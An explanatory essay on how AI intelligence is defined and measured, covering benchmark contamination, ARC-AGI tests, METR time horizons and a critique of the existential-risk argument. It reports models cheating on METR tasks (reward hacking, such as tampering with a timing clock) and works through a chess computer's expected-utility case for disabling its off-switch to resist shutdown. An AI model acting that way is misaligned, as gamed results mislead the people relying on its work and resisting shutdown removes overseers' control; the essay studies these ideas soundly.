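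Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that designers should first define the ability they want to measure, then build a test to fit that definition, and then check that the scores reflect it. They cite Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half of the benchmarks either had no definition of what they were supposed to measure or relied on a contested one. A little under half came with neither an argument nor evidence for their validity. A benchmark may be valid even if nobody has shown that it is, but users then have little reason to trust that it measures the ability it is named for.

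A benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, may also appear in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memorisation rather than ability, as when a patient has memorised the letters on an optician's chart. Developers have commercial reasons not to be too careful about this. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the published results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks.

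They also criticise OpenAI for paying for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI produced. The two organisations kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced a new model's FrontierMath results in December 2024, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders had good reason to be suspicious, but this is not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

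Some remedies partly address contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or using similar new ones, and Burnell and colleagues want private tests and outside auditors. These remedies don't guarantee construct validity, because a new, unpublished question can still measure the wrong thing, as another word with a missing letter would have done for GPT-4.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

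In the 2026 *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current large language models have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each field. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability. They reason that it would be unfair to expect a machine to know everything, since no person does.

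They arranged the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, which Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They concluded that leading models had already reached the first two tiers.

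The evidence for the lowest tier is weaker than it looks. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they judged real humans to be human. A perfect imitation would pass as human only as often as people do, so the result suggests that the judges had a mistaken idea of how people write, and that GPT-4.5 fitted it. The evidence for the expert tier is harder to dismiss, but the worries about training data and construct validity apply to it.

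Chen and colleagues defend judging machines by their behaviour on the grounds that we judge other people the same way. When we decide whether other humans are intelligent, they write, we "do not attempt to peer inside their heads" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They say we consider how people behave, talk and solve problems, and that no single test is decisive.

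### Is behaviour enough?

In a comment on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that this is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever would best explain the evidence. It should therefore take account of everything one knows, including how a system came to exist. He says that shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely if they know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

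A calculation makes the point clearer. Suppose a student has a 0.5 probability of understanding a topic. If she understands it, she has a 0.9 probability of answering a hard question correctly, and if she doesn't, the probability is 0.1. After a correct answer, the probability that she understands is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9$$

Now suppose she has her phone, so that even without understanding she would have a 0.8 probability of answering correctly. The same answer then raises the probability that she understands only from 0.5 to about 0.53, so it isn't prejudice to treat the two cases differently.

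Maudlin is right that identical behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another. How much weaker it is for a language model depends on how well the model could have done without the relevant understanding. A model could perhaps do very well without it on a question with a published answer, but that is a less convincing explanation of success on an unfamiliar problem that takes many original steps.

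Maudlin also objects in principle to judging intelligence by responses alone. A large enough look-up table could give the right response to anything a person might type, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He thinks that calling something intelligent partly describes how it produces its answers, so he uses the word differently from Legg and Hutter, who define it by performance alone.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, says the claim that AGI has arrived comes from functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, regardless of what it is made of. But that role usually includes the state's connections with other inner states as well as its effect on behaviour. A functionalist can therefore agree with Maudlin about the look-up table and still think that a language model might be intelligent.

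Alfredo Vannacci made a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* (Vannacci, 2026). He argues that we have no explanation of human cognitive behaviour other than intelligence, but that we do have one for language models. Engineers built them to predict the next chunk of text, and he thinks this accounts for what they do without reference to intelligence.

This objection is weaker than Maudlin's. Knowing what engineers trained a model to do does not tell us how the model does it, and Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose. Even a complete account might not rule out intelligence. A pocket calculator adds even though its circuits fully explain its answers. Similarly, if neuroscientists explained every human thought by brain mechanisms, we would not conclude that people had never been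 intelligent.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, rely more on experiments. They cite a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models tended to answer confidently. They also cite tests of medical reasoning on which models remained accurate when key information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the task. If a model can pass without the information the answer is supposed to depend on, the test is not measuring medical reasoning.

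These are good reasons to distrust particular scores. The economic evidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues give is less relevant. They cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms had gained much from it. Chen and colleagues reply to this sort of argument that profitability is not part of intelligence, and firms can be slow to adopt a capable system for many reasons. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that current models struggle with long tasks and need a lot of human help. That describes the systems of early 2026, and new ones could make it false without anyone changing a definition.

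The term AGI had no single original definition, although critics accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening one that had been stable for years. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently suggested it in 2001 as the title of a book, which described AGI as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and as being able to learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was created. A system could meet Gubrud's definition without the degree of self-understanding that the book described.

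### Is human intelligence general?

Unlike Chen and colleagues and most of their critics, LeCun denies that general intelligence exists, because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at recognising faces, using language and moving through a room, but poor at many tasks that are easy for computers. They may seem more general than they are because they seldom notice problems they cannot think about. In the experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, university researchers did no better than Q-learning, which is at least consistent with this view.

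Chen and colleagues mention the view that even humans lack general intelligence. They call it coherent but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse", in a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes on Daily Nous. They could have added that whether the view is right depends on what "general" means. If it means good at every possible problem, the no-free-lunch theorems show that nothing is general, and LeCun is right. If it means good at roughly the range of problems that people can handle, humans have general intelligence by definition, and the question is whether machines do too. LeCun could accept everything that Chen and colleagues say about the abilities of current models and still refuse to call them general.

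If he is right that human intelligence is specialised, a score of 100 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues shows that a system has the human set of specialities. It would not show that the system could handle problems outside that set, or that a system with a lower score was less able overall. Burnell and colleagues concede part of this point, saying that AI systems will probably develop abilities that don't fit their list.

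### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several definitions of AGI using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only when AGI meant performance on tasks. It failed when AGI meant a full profile of human abilities, a high level on a scale of capabilities, or efficiency at learning new skills. There was not enough evidence to decide when AGI meant replacing human workers. He did all the scoring himself, so the details are uncertain, but the same systems clearly can meet one definition and fail another.

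He infers that more evidence about what AI systems can do will not be enough to end the debate. This is true of only some parts of the debate.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do high scores come from having seen similar questions? | Fact | Results on new, private questions |
| Do models fail when a task changes slightly? | Fact | Tests with small, planned changes |
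| Do models reach their answers in the way people do? | Fact | Studies of their inner workings and their errors |
| Must an intelligent system reach its answers in that way? | Definition | A decision about what the word is for |
| Can great skill in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory? | Definition | A decision about which tasks matter |
| Does general intelligence require a body? | Definition | A decision about which human abilities count as cognitive |

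Chen and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether general intelligence requires a body. They consider it a human-centred bias to demand one, and point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. But Daniel Story observes on Daily Nous that their own definition is human-centred, since it refers to the tasks that humans can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, a system without a body lacks something the definition covers. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms were interchangeable.

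They also deny that intelligence requires forming one's own goals, though they accept that current language models don't form independent goals as humans do. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but does nothing until someone asks. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, replies that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in new situations, and that an example is not an argument against this.

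The oracle has breadth and depth but no initiative. Whether it is generally intelligent depends on the definition. It meets Chen and colleagues' standard if its answers cover enough subjects. To meet Müller and Cannon's, it would also have to be able to ask whether answering questions was worth doing, and no number of correct answers to other people's questions would show that it could.

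## Can intelligence be measured by performance on new and long tasks?

An AI system's training data may contain a test's questions, so some researchers test systems on tasks that aren't in that data. Others measure how long the tasks a system can finish are, based on the time a person would need to do them.

### Why skill alone is a poor measure

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless one knows how the system acquired it. Developers can produce skill by building in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying huge amounts of training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and play by looking up the situation most like the current one. With enough stored situations, it would play that game very well but be useless at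 any other.

Chollet cites OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, because people have to learn chess before they can play it well. A machine's developers may have done most of that work for it. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program, the program's correct answers show only that the engineer is intelligent.

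Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I=\underset{T\in\text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The average covers all the tasks $T$ in a chosen range, or scope. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough and $\omega_T$ is how much we value reaching it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. The fraction compares three quantities, all relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

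- **Priors ($P$):** how much of the information in that program the system contains before training.
- **Experience ($E$):** how much relevant information the system receives in training that is new to it. If it fails to absorb something and has to see it again, the information counts again, so $E$ can be greater than 1.
- **Generalisation difficulty ($G$):** how much of that program one would still have to work out, given the system's initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. If the training covers everything in the test, $G$ is zero.

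Chollet compares a fast learner, which absorbs what it needs in the first 10 steps of a course, with a slow learner that needs 100. Suppose each step counts for 0.04 of experience, both systems start with priors of 0.1, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Both reach the same skill, and for simplicity $\omega_T$, $\theta_T$ and $p_C$ are all 1.

- Fast learner: 0.5 / (0.1 + 10 × 0.04) = 1
- Slow learner: 0.5 / (0.1 + 100 × 0.04) = 0.12

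A test of skill would rank them equal, but by Chollet's measure the fast learner is about eight times as intelligent. A developer might build 90 per cent of the solution into a third system, which would then need only one step of training. It would have little left to work out, so $G$ might be 0.05, giving a score of 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.04), or about 0.05. This system needs the least training but has the lowest score, because its developer supplied most of the solution.

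Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence covers every computable environment that meets their conditions. Chollet thinks a score makes sense only for a limited range of tasks, and recommends using the tasks that people can learn. Like LeCun, he considers people specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

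Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since it relies on the same kind of shortest-program length as universal intelligence. The concept also covers only part of what people mean by "intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. His measure is most useful for predicting how a system will handle something unfamiliar. Measuring skill is better for finding out what a system can do today, because a system that needed 45,000 years of practice can still beat its opponents.

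Chollet's definition leaves out reflection on goals. He assumes that the system aims to do well at whatever task it gets, and says he does not try to model why it has that aim.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. The test-taker sees a few examples of input grids with their outputs, works out the rule and applies it to a new input. The answer must be the whole output grid, including its size. In one puzzle, each input contains several small shapes, and the output shows only the shape that appears most often.

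The puzzles avoid words and learned symbols. They assume only knowledge that Chollet, following a theory in developmental psychology, considers innate, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be compared. Every puzzle has its own rule, and some are kept private so that developers can't train on them.

ARC does not calculate Chollet's formula. The original version's score is just the percentage of puzzles solved, and Chollet acknowledged that he had neither measured the puzzles' generalisation difficulty nor shown that success on them predicts success elsewhere. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs competitions and publishes official scores. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the test has changed since the original version.

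| Version | Released | What the test-taker does | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Finds the rule behind a few pairs of grids | About 30 seconds per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Finds rules with several steps or with symbols to interpret | About 300 seconds per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Plays a new game without instructions | A few minutes for most games |

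The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute-force search. An entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a model continues to learn from each puzzle's examples during the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, observes that systems trained this way can outperform models that rely on what they learned earlier. The winning team in 2025 solved 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 with a small model. Large commercial models have since scored much higher, and in July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

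These gains may partly reflect practice. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model was given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

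### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a handful of possible actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do and how to win by experimenting. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers made 25 public games for demonstration, a semi-private set of 55 for testing commercial models, and another 55 for competitions.

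The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each completed level, it is the ratio of the human number of actions to the system's number, squared. The human number is roughly the median among people who finished the level. If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25 per cent for the level and one that needs 40 scores about 6 per cent. Later levels count for more, and an uncompleted level scores zero. Credit for beating the human number is capped.

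The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so a typical person would probably not finish them all. The human figure for each level also comes only from people who completed that level.

At the release in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private set was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models scored only 0.43 and 0.18 per cent.

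There is some disagreement about why the games were so hard for models. The designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well systems do. If so, a low score might partly measure how badly a model reads a grid of numbers, much as GPT-4's trouble with missing letters reflected how it takes in text.

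The ARC Prize Foundation had evidence against this explanation. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent when researchers gave it a specially designed harness, so it must have been able to perceive that game well enough. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it sees and remembers. In another game, the model scored 0 with or without the harness, so perception could still have been the obstacle there.

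### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference comes from the harness.

With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write and loses the rest of its reasoning after each request. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they remain usable.

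ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the lowest setting with the adapter than on the highest setting without it. Keeping its earlier work evidently helped more than thinking longer about each move. OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

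Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with a score of 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. But TNW's headline overstates the case. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter preserves and condenses the model's own work, and Astra still had to work out the games.

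The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, so it is better for comparing models. The adapter is better for finding out what Astra can do the way people use it. It may also be fairer for comparisons with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

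### What ARC Prize concludes

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed people in action efficiency on this test. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI system able to solve the games would need many more actions than people. Astra's notes suggest it had understood how the games worked. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects and for plans, such as which moving part to extend first and how far.

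OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that AGI has arrived. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, limits the claim of human parity to the benchmark in a statement quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

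Chollet's own definition gives another reason for caution. His formula divides by prior knowledge as well as by experience, but action efficiency counts only a system's experience from its first move in a game. Two models could get the same score even if one had trained on thousands of similar games and the other on none. To compare Astra's intelligence with a person's in Chollet's sense, we would need to know how much relevant preparation each had.

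Action efficiency also does not include cost. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses. The cost difference matters to an employer deciding whether to use the system, but it has little to do with how quickly the system learns from experience.

### Finding a goal is different from judging one

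The ARC Prize Foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, and says the player must use its "own intrinsic drive" and clues in the game to decide what to aim for. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written while the games were in development, calls the ability "goal acquisition". Both terms could suggest that the games test whether a system can choose its own goals.

But each game has a win condition that its designer fixed in advance. In the original tests, the foundation also told every model, "Your goal is to win," but the model had to find out what counted as winning.

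A new employee whose manager gives her no instructions might work out from her colleagues' reactions that the manager wants the shelves in alphabetical order. This takes observation and intelligent guesswork, and she may have to notice things that at first seemed irrelevant. She can do all this without asking whether the shelves should be in alphabetical order, or whether she wants to work there. Similarly, a detective can work out what a thief is after without sharing or evaluating the thief's aim.

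ARC-AGI-3 tests more than chess does, because the player has to discover what matters without being told. This requires some ability to widen the frame, but not reflection on final goals. As in the coin game, a player who decided that winning wasn't worth the trouble would get a low score.

### How METR measures time horizons

The games in ARC-AGI-3 take minutes, but many jobs take days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time skilled people need to do them. If an expert needs four hours to find a fault in a program, finding it counts as a four-hour task, even if a model does it in ten minutes.

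METR first times people on a set of tasks, mostly involving software, and then has the model attempt them. Models usually succeed less often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. In symbols,

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(\log_2 t-\log_2 h)}}$$

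where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 1. It should succeed on 73 per cent of 30-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 27 per cent of two-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon, for someone who needs more reliable results, is only about 23 minutes.

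METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave 50 per cent horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March METR fixed a problem in its calculations, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but could only say that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

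METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Locating a 50 per cent point requires tasks on which the model often fails, and METR has too few of these for a very capable model. The figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is therefore easier to interpret than the higher ones. It means that the model has a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks like METR's that would take a person about 12 hours, which does not show that it could replace a person for a day and a half in any job.

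### When a model cheats

METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour working weeks, if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust.

How cheating is scored can greatly change the measured horizon. Suppose a model honestly completes 40 per cent of a set of 16-hour tasks and passes another 30 per cent by cheating. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. With the same slope as before, these rates give horizons of about 12 and 29 hours. A flatter curve would put the two further apart. The 29-hour horizon is also longer than any task in the set, so it depends on the curve keeping its shape for longer tasks.

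Agents can cheat on a test because the goal it scores can differ from the goal its designer intended. Suppose a designer asks an agent to make a program run faster and uses a clock to check the result. An agent that tampers with the clock achieves the scored goal but not the intended one. Whether it has "achieved the goal" therefore depends on which goal is meant.

An agent can meet a test's scored goal without meeting the intended one, even if it doesn't cheat. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an examination of ten well-known tests of AI agents, which found flawed tasks in seven. Agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one set of airline booking tasks. Those passes showed no skill, whereas an agent might need considerable skill to tamper with a clock, even though the designer didn't want it to do that.

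If the goal is whatever earns reward, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, a successful cheat shows as much intelligence as an honest solution that earns the same reward. The strict count is much more informative for someone deciding whether to give a model seven weeks of work, because that person wants the work rather than the score. But the strict count could underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the problem honestly if the shortcut had not been there. METR could test this by removing the shortcut and running the task again.

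A model that cheats on a task may have rejected the goal people gave it, misunderstood the request, or learned in training to pursue high scores by any available means. In all three cases, the score doesn't show that the model evaluated whether the goal it was given or the one it pursued was worthwhile. The time horizon measures only instrumental intelligence, and only after someone has decided which of those goals to judge success by.

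## Does the case for existential risk from AI use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the argument for existential risk. But they think the singularity claim is true only of general intelligence and the orthogonality thesis only of instrumental intelligence, in which case the conclusion does not follow.

### Marking the two meanings

Müller and Cannon mark the meanings with small letters, g for general and i for instrumental. In these terms, the argument is:

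1. Superintelligent$_g$ AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence$_i$ can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

This argument is invalid because both premises could be true in a world where humanity is safe. Such a world could have some machines that are brilliant at reaching whatever goals their designers give them, including murderous ones. These machines never consider anything outside the problem in front of them, so anyone can switch them off. The world could also have machines with general intelligence, which nobody can switch off. But whenever one of these has a goal that would lead it to kill people, it thinks the goal over and gives it up. The real world may be nothing like this, but an argument is valid only if its premises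 guarantee its conclusion.

Müller and Cannon take both meanings from Bostrom. Their reading of the orthogonality thesis is well supported, because Bostrom explains the thesis in terms of instrumental reasoning. Their reading of the singularity claim is less well supported, because they take his definition of superintelligence to mean a greater degree of human intelligence, when the definition is about how well an intellect performs across domains. A machine could write better books on ethics than any philosopher, and so meet the definition in that domain, without applying ethics to its own goal.

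Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would hold only for the instrumental part, not for a generally intelligent machine as a whole. Suppose a commander has a staff officer who can plan any operation equally well, whether it is a rescue or a massacre. The officer's skill doesn't limit what the army might do, but the commander decides which plans to carry out and might refuse to order a massacre.

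This reply shows that what is true of the part may not be true of the whole, but not that the orthogonality thesis is false of the whole. The general's judgement rules out massacres only if it reliably leads her to reject them, and many real generals who could reflect on their goals have ordered massacres.

Müller and Cannon say that highly capable instrumental AI could still do very significant damage, perhaps on a catastrophic scale, if people design or use it badly. They deny that this danger comes from superintelligence or a singularity, and think that controlling such systems would be a very different problem. They also acknowledge that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument, and that the stakes are high enough to justify further work.

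### What takes a chess computer off the board?

The obvious repair is to give "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, one has to defend the orthogonality thesis for agents that can question their goals, which Müller and Cannon think would take very substantial new arguments. If it means instrumental intelligence, one has to defend the singularity claim for agents that only look for good ways to achieve their existing goals.

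Müller and Cannon grant that a machine with superhuman instrumental intelligence is possible, but doubt that it would be an existential risk. They point to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It plays far better than any human but is no threat to anyone. More skill at the game would not make it dangerous, since it would still have no information about anything else.

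They contrast AlphaZero with a chess computer imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose only goal is to maximise its chess performance. After improving itself, this computer realises that it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and that it can't play at all if it doesn't survive. It might then study its opponents' psychology, or even conclude that the safest plan is to take all the world's energy or kill everyone. Unlike AlphaZero, it reasons outside the frame of chess moves.

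Expected utility helps show what has changed. Suppose a chess computer has a 0.95 probability of winning a match if it stays on, but there is a 0.1 probability that someone will switch it off before the end. It could divert some of its computing time to disabling the switch, which would lower the probability of a switch-off to 0.01 and its probability of winning if it stays on to 0.94. A win has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0.

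- Just play: 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855
- Disable the switch and play: 0.99 × 0.94 ≈ 0.931

Omohundro's computer and AlphaZero both choose whatever gives them the best chance of winning. Omohundro's computer disables the switch because its model of the world includes itself, its power supply and people, and because it can act on them. AlphaZero never evaluates that option, because its model contains only positions and moves.

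AlphaZero could not acquire such a model by getting better at chess. A million times the computing power would let it search many more positions, but only chess positions. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that the story of the chess computer leaves out a difficult step. The computer's designers would have to supply a much broader model of the world, or train it on something much broader than games.

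They then argue that an agent able to take this step should also be able to question its goal. They quote Russell's remark that a machine would look after itself without being told to, because "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". They ask why a machine that can realise this would not also see the relevance of reflecting on its goals, and say that "the line seems to be arbitrary".

The calculation, however, clearly distinguishes the switch from the thought that winning is unimportant. The switch matters because it changes the probability of winning. The thought would change only the utilities, and the computer has no reason to change those just because its model of the world has grown. Müller and Cannon cite the philosopher O. B. Vassend, who observes that formal decision theory does not prevent an agent from updating its utility function instead of its probabilities. That is true, but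 the standard theory has a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence and none for revising utilities, so an agent that revised its utilities would need some further principle.

### What could an improved AlphaGo think?

Müller and Cannon illustrate their objection with AlphaGo+++, their hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. They list 14 thoughts that it might have. According to the view they are criticising, these four would be accessible to it:

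- It could win by bribing its opponent, so it will rob a bank to get the money.
- It cannot win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would improve its chances of achieving its goals.
- It should kill all humans, because it would then be more likely to win.

The other ten would supposedly be inaccessible, but each has a related claim that a system could accept even if it cared only about winning.

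| Supposedly inaccessible thought | What a system that cares only about winning could accept |
|---|---|
| Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery | People admire players who win fairly |
| I am responsible for my actions | People will blame me for what I do |
| Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights | People would suffer, and would say that I had violated their rights |
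| Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal | It would destroy nearly everything that people value |
| Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal | People trust those who keep their promises |
| Stabbing people hurts them, so one should avoid it, other things being equal | Stabbing people hurts them |
| Some things are more important than my winning at Go | Most people care more about other things |
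| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | An agent with inconsistent goals may undo its own work |
| Some goals are better than others | People consider some goals better than others |
| The most overall utility is better than the least | People would be happier in a world with more pleasure and less pain |

Many of the claims on the right would help the system win. If it needed human helpers, for example, it would benefit from knowing that people trust those who keep promises, and it would keep its own promises whenever breaking them might make it lose a game. Müller and Cannon worry that a machine could not be superhuman at reaching its goals without understanding people's intentions and their ethical reflections. It probably could not, but understanding an ethical concern is different from sharing it. A confidence trickster has to understand what his victims hope for and what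 they consider fair in order to rob them.

Häggström points out that "accessible" could mean two things. A thought is weakly accessible to a system if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is true. All the thoughts on the list must be weakly accessible to a superintelligent machine, because people can consider them and the machine by definition has every meaningful human cognitive ability.

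Strong accessibility is different because intelligence involves rejecting falsehoods as well as accepting truths. Häggström's example is the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude this, and nobody would consider that a gap in its abilities. If AlphaGo+++ never concludes that killing all humans has negative utility, that may be because the claim is false.

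Häggström thinks the claim about killing everyone is false if "utility" means utility for AlphaGo+++. The system values only wins, and "other things being equal" implies that the number of wins stays the same, so killing everyone has zero utility. By the same reasoning, keeping a promise is no better than breaking it if neither affects the number of wins.

This answer works only if Müller and Cannon meant utility for the system. They can reply that they meant utility in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's sense, which concerns pleasure and pain, whoever feels them. Häggström considers this reading too. He agrees that the system could work out that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. But he expects it to kill everyone anyway, because its goal is to win at Go and the truth about pleasure and suffering gives it no reason to stop. He allows that his answer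 would fail if there were objective moral truths that motivated every sufficiently intelligent agent to act on them.

A thought can therefore be accessible in both of Häggström's senses and still have no effect on what an agent pursues. This is the central point of Leonard Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* He says the orthogonality thesis claims that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligent machine might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and still have no motivation to do it.

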